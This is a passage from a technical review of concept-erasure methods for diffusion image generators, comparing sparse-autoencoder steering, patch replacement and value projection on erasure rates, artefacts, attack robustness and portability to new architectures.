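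Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles that comes with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to generate them. After they erased a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of images, but still recognised 98.7% of other styles and 98.1% of objects. When they erased an object, the classifier failed to recognise it in only 84.2% of images, and its recognition of styles fell to 76.8%. SalUn, which fine-tunes a selected subset of the weights, scored better overall on objects.

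Each new model requires choosing the block again, recording new activations, training the autoencoders, recomputing the scores and tuning $\gamma$. Cywiński and Deja tuned $\gamma$ separately for each object, with values from −1 to −30. Erasure can also fail on new concepts in the same model. An autoencoder trained on half of the styles erased the other half in only 51% of images.

### Concept Steerers: features inside the text encoder

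Kim and Ghadiyaram put the sparse autoencoder in the text encoder instead. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained it on outputs of the tenth of CLIP's twelve layers, using the I2P prompts. To erase a concept, they encode a phrase that describes it, such as a list of words for nudity, and add the result to the user's prompt with a negative strength $\lambda$:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\, z(x_C)\big)$$

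Here $x$ holds the user's text vectors and $x_C$ those of the phrase. The operator doesn't have to look for individual features, so a new concept needs only a new phrase. But unlike SAeUron, the method has no threshold and changes harmless prompts by the same amount.

The table shows the percentage of images with nudity. The attack figures are averages over four sets of prompts. TraSCE, like SAFREE, works during generation without changing the model's weights.

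| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | Attacks | CLIP score | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.8 | 87.1 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 3.02 |
| ESD | 2.9 | 16.5 | 30.2 | 18.2 | – |
| MACE | 1.5 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 16.8 | – |
| SAFREE | 1.5 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 19.3 | 4.24 |
| TraSCE | 0.5 | 5.8 | 29.9 | 17.4 | 15.62 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.4 | 4.3 | 30.8 | 18.7 | 3.16 |

Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness to attacks, but MACE has a better average in their own table, although its images match prompts less well. The I2P result may overstate the method's performance, because the autoencoder was trained on the same prompts. Steering takes only 0.14 seconds per image. In a survey of 22 people, 44.7% of choices between harmless images favoured the steered version and 44.9% favoured the original. Violence was harder to remove than nudity, and 43.7% of attack prompts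 still produced violent images.

The method also works on other architectures, but each text encoder needed a new autoencoder. SDXL-Turbo has two encoders, and Kim and Ghadiyaram used features from both. For FLUX.1 [dev], they trained an autoencoder on the 23rd of T5's 24 layers, with 65,536 features instead of the 3,072 used for nudity in CLIP. They show sample images for FLUX.1 but give no erasure rate. They also steer only T5, so the concept could still reach the image model through the CLIP summary vector.

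Two generators that share a text encoder may not need separate autoencoders. One trained on FLUX.1's T5 encoder could also work for Stable Diffusion 3, though the best steering strength might differ. Steering the text encoder is poorly suited to blocking a concept that comes from an uploaded image. SAeUron is better suited to this because it intervenes inside the image model, but Cywiński and Deja tested it only with text prompts.

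### Erasure that breaks the picture

SAeUron's object erasure looks fragile under UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that adjusts five extra tokens over 40 attempts. The share of images in which the classifier misses the target falls from 83.7% to 34.2%. Cywiński and Deja reply that the object is still absent. The classifier has to name something even when nothing recognisable has replaced the object, so it guesses, and the attack counts a lucky guess as a success. With 20 classes and independent random guesses, the chance of at least one hit in 40 attempts would be

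$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

Their explanation is therefore plausible, and the CLIP similarity between image and target hardly rises after the attack (from 0.233 to 0.240). But the explanation also casts doubt on the score before the attack, because UnlearnCanvas counts an erasure as successful even if the classifier can't name the target because the image is a mess.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how often this happens. They tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder: SAeUron, an existing autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, and two that train with labels. Those two are their own SAEmnesia, which uses the labels to tie each concept to one feature, and G-SAE, which they adapted from language models.

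They first recorded activations with and without steering. At the median multiplier, 19% to 84% of the steered values fell outside the original distribution. Vector lengths, normally around 100, sometimes reached 1,000. The next layer received no such inputs in training. The same effect occurred in the invented example, where a multiplier of −20 made the activation 15 times as long.

Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, then checked the images for blank patches, ghostly outlines and similar artefacts. It detected them in 1% to 2% of images from the unedited models and in roughly half of the images generated with steering.

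Cassano and colleagues instead use the autoencoder only to find the target. Their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), marks every position where a selected feature is unusually active, and the positions next to it. It then overwrites the vectors there with vectors from random unmarked positions in the same feature map. Every inserted vector therefore comes from the model itself, and the method has no multiplier to tune.

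| Autoencoder | Values outside the original distribution | Artefacts, steering → PER | Erased object not recognised, steering → PER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% → 16.3% | 87.2% → 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% → 15.5% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% → 22.5% | 78.1% → 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% → 8.0% | 13.9% → 14.4% |

People rated steering lower than Qwen2-VL did. Eighteen annotators looked at a subset of 150 images and found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, 10.0% of PER's and none of the unedited model's. In a second study, they preferred PER in 74.8% of 1,183 judgements and SAEmnesia in 3.6%, and rated both bad in 19.5%.

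A low count from a nudity detector doesn't prove that a method has erased nudity, because the count can also fall when images are damaged. On I2P, SAEmnesia reduced the count of exposed body parts from 743 to 47, but 98% of the images had artefacts. PER left 27 exposed body parts, with artefacts in 39.7% of images.

The evidence that unusual activations cause the artefacts is good but incomplete. SDXL Turbo has three times as many out-of-range values as SAeUron but only slightly more artefacts, so the amount of shift predicts the damage poorly. Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron also omits the step that adds back the reconstruction error. If their code omits it too, some of the damage comes from poor reconstruction, since SAeUron's object autoencoder leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained.

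PER hardly erases anything in SDXL Turbo, so its clean pictures there are weak evidence that it works. In SAeUron's pictures without dogs, PER reduced artefacts only from 56.9% to 52.9%. It also doesn't solve the problem with attacks. After attacks, the classifier missed the target in 28.3% of SAeUron's images with PER and 34.2% without it.

All of these tests used U-Nets. In a model with joint attention, the text tokens would still carry the target concept after PER had removed it from the image tokens, and the next block could reintroduce it there.

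### SAEParate: keeping concepts in separate features

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, see a different fault in SAeUron. A sparse autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations may use the same feature for several concepts, so suppressing cartoon dogs also damages cartoon flowers. Their method, SAEParate, adds a loss that uses concept labels. With $u_i$ for the feature vector of sample $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathcal{P}(i)$ for the other samples of the same concept,

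$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k / \tau)}$$

This ordinary contrastive loss pulls samples of one concept together, unlike EraseAnything's reversed version. The temperature $\tau$ is again 0.07, so a sample with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 300 times as much in the sum in the denominator as one with 0.5. Each $u_i$ is an average over the image, weighted by how strongly each position attends to the concept's words, so the background contributes little. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra hidden layer. In an ablation with less training data, the share of erased objects that went unrecognised rose from 58.1% to 83.8% with the loss alone and to 95.6% with both changes. The extra layer alone lowered it to 47.6%.

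| Test | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| Erased object not recognised | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| Other objects recognised | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Styles recognised after erasing an object | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Erased combination, such as cartoon dogs, not recognised | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Style consistency after erasing a combination | 17.0% | 93.5% |
| Other dog breeds recognised after erasing golden retrievers | 33.1% | 77.2% |
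| Other content recognised after erasing five objects in turn | 5.0% | 87.7% |

The last row qualifies the claim in *SAeUron* that the method scales seamlessly to many concepts, which rested on six styles.

Papers report different results for SAeUron. Kim and colleagues found that the classifier recognises styles in 95.6% of images after object erasure, while Cassano and colleagues found 74.1%. PER's largest improvement for SAeUron was on this score, from 74.1% to 86.6%, but 86.6% would be a decline from Kim and colleagues' baseline.

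SAEParate could partly answer the objection about artefacts, though Kim and colleagues call that problem "orthogonal" to theirs and report no artefact rate. For the 20 objects, its median published multiplier is −0.25, compared with −7.5 for SAeUron. If a feature belongs to a single concept, a smaller multiplier may be enough, and the activation then stays closer to its normal range. The comparison is rough because both methods also multiply by the feature's average activation, which can differ between autoencoders. For combinations of object and style, SAEParate needs multipliers between −1 and −11, so the risk of artefacts returns in its most impressive test. Running the artefact test from *Look But Don't Touch* on SAEParate would show whether it reduces artefacts.

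Generation takes about 2% longer with either method on Kim and colleagues' hardware, less than the 10% that Cywiński and Deja estimated for SAeUron. Training takes a lot of compute, with the object autoencoder needing 46 hours on an NVIDIA B200, a far more powerful GPU than the one used for SAeUron.

### A first test in a diffusion transformer

Kim and colleagues also tried a simplified SAEParate in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, which uses joint attention. They first checked at which depths a simple classifier could tell the 20 objects apart, then attached the autoencoder to the image tokens after block 8 of 24. They expected two difficulties. As with PER, the text tokens might reintroduce the concept into the image after the intervention. SAEParate's weighted average would need a substitute for the cross-attention maps, such as the part of the joint attention map in which image tokens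 attend to text.

The classifier missed the erased object in 43.3% of images with SAeUron and 71.7% with SAEParate. It recognised other objects in 70.8% and 60.3% of images, respectively. Since the classifier was trained on UnlearnCanvas pictures, it probably makes many mistakes on this model's images even without erasure, and the paper gives no baseline. A fairer measure is how much more often it missed the target than other objects, which is 14 percentage points for SAeUron and 32 for SAEParate. Both methods therefore affect the target more than other objects, but the gap is much smaller than in the U-Net, where it is 91 points for SAEParate.

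The idea carried over to the new architecture, but everything fitted to the old one had to be replaced. CLEAR, which puts a sparse autoencoder in a video model's text encoder, also trains a new autoencoder for each text encoder.

### Steering without a sparse autoencoder

Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute. Semantic Steering instead uses a single vector in selected blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Applying the vector adds almost nothing to generation time, but a vector from one model can't be reused in the other because the two learned their internal representations separately. A direction that represents nudity in one has no particular meaning in the other. The blocks also have to be chosen again for each model.

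CGCE uses a classifier to adjust the text embeddings of image and video models. The classifier can detect when a prompt is unrelated to the target concept, which is an advantage over Concept Steerers' fixed addition. CGCE should be about as portable as Concept Steerers. The same classifier can be used with every image or video generator that has the same text encoder, but a new encoder requires a new classifier.

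Uni-AdaVD, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes a component of the value vectors, which their experiment with cats and dogs had identified as the part of the text stream that decides what FLUX.1 draws. With $v$ for the value vector of a word in the prompt and $v_c$ for that of the target, the simplest such removal is

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot v_c}{\|v_c\|^2}\,v_c$$

Suppose the target is Snoopy and $v_c = (2, 0)$. The value for "Snoopy" in a prompt then becomes $(0, 0)$, and the value for "beagle" changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. "Beagle" loses the component it shares with "Snoopy", so a practical method has to limit the removal for related words. This approach comes closest to running unchanged across architectures, because all attention layers have values and the model itself computes $v_c$ from the target's name, so there is no separate network to train. Joint attention complicates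 it because the text values depend on the image after the first block.

ActErase replaces activations instead of pushing them along a direction. Its advantage should be similar to PER's, since activations the model produced itself are less likely to fall outside the range that later layers can handle, provided they fit their new surroundings.

| Method | What can stay the same | What a new model needs |
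|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, SAEParate | The rule for suppressing features | A layer, an autoencoder, feature scores and multipliers |
| PER | The replacement rule | An autoencoder that finds the target |
| Concept Steerers | The autoencoder, if the text encoder is the same | Otherwise a new autoencoder and layer |
| Semantic Steering | The way the vector is applied | A vector and a choice of blocks |
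| CGCE | The classifier, if the text encoder is the same | Otherwise a new classifier |
| Uni-AdaVD | The projection | The target's value vectors, which the model computes |
| ActErase | The replacement step | Replacement activations from that model |

### Switching the intervention off

Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that an operator can remove the intervention when it is no longer needed. This is an advantage for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because users can't change the code and the company can erase different concepts for different customers with one set of weights. But anyone who has the weights can recover the original model by running it without the intervention. The same is true of Differential Vector Erasure and CleanVideo.

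Some of these interventions could become permanent. A developer can add a constant vector to a layer's bias before releasing the model. If the target's value direction is also constant, the projection can go into the value matrix:

$$W_V' = \left(I - \frac{v_c v_c^{T}}{\|v_c\|^2}\right) W_V$$

The result is a closed-form edit much like UCE's, with no extra code to delete. It suits FLUX.1's dual-stream blocks better than its single-stream blocks, where it would also alter the image tokens. Interventions that depend on the prompt or position, such as those in SAeUron and PER, can't be reduced to a fixed matrix this way.
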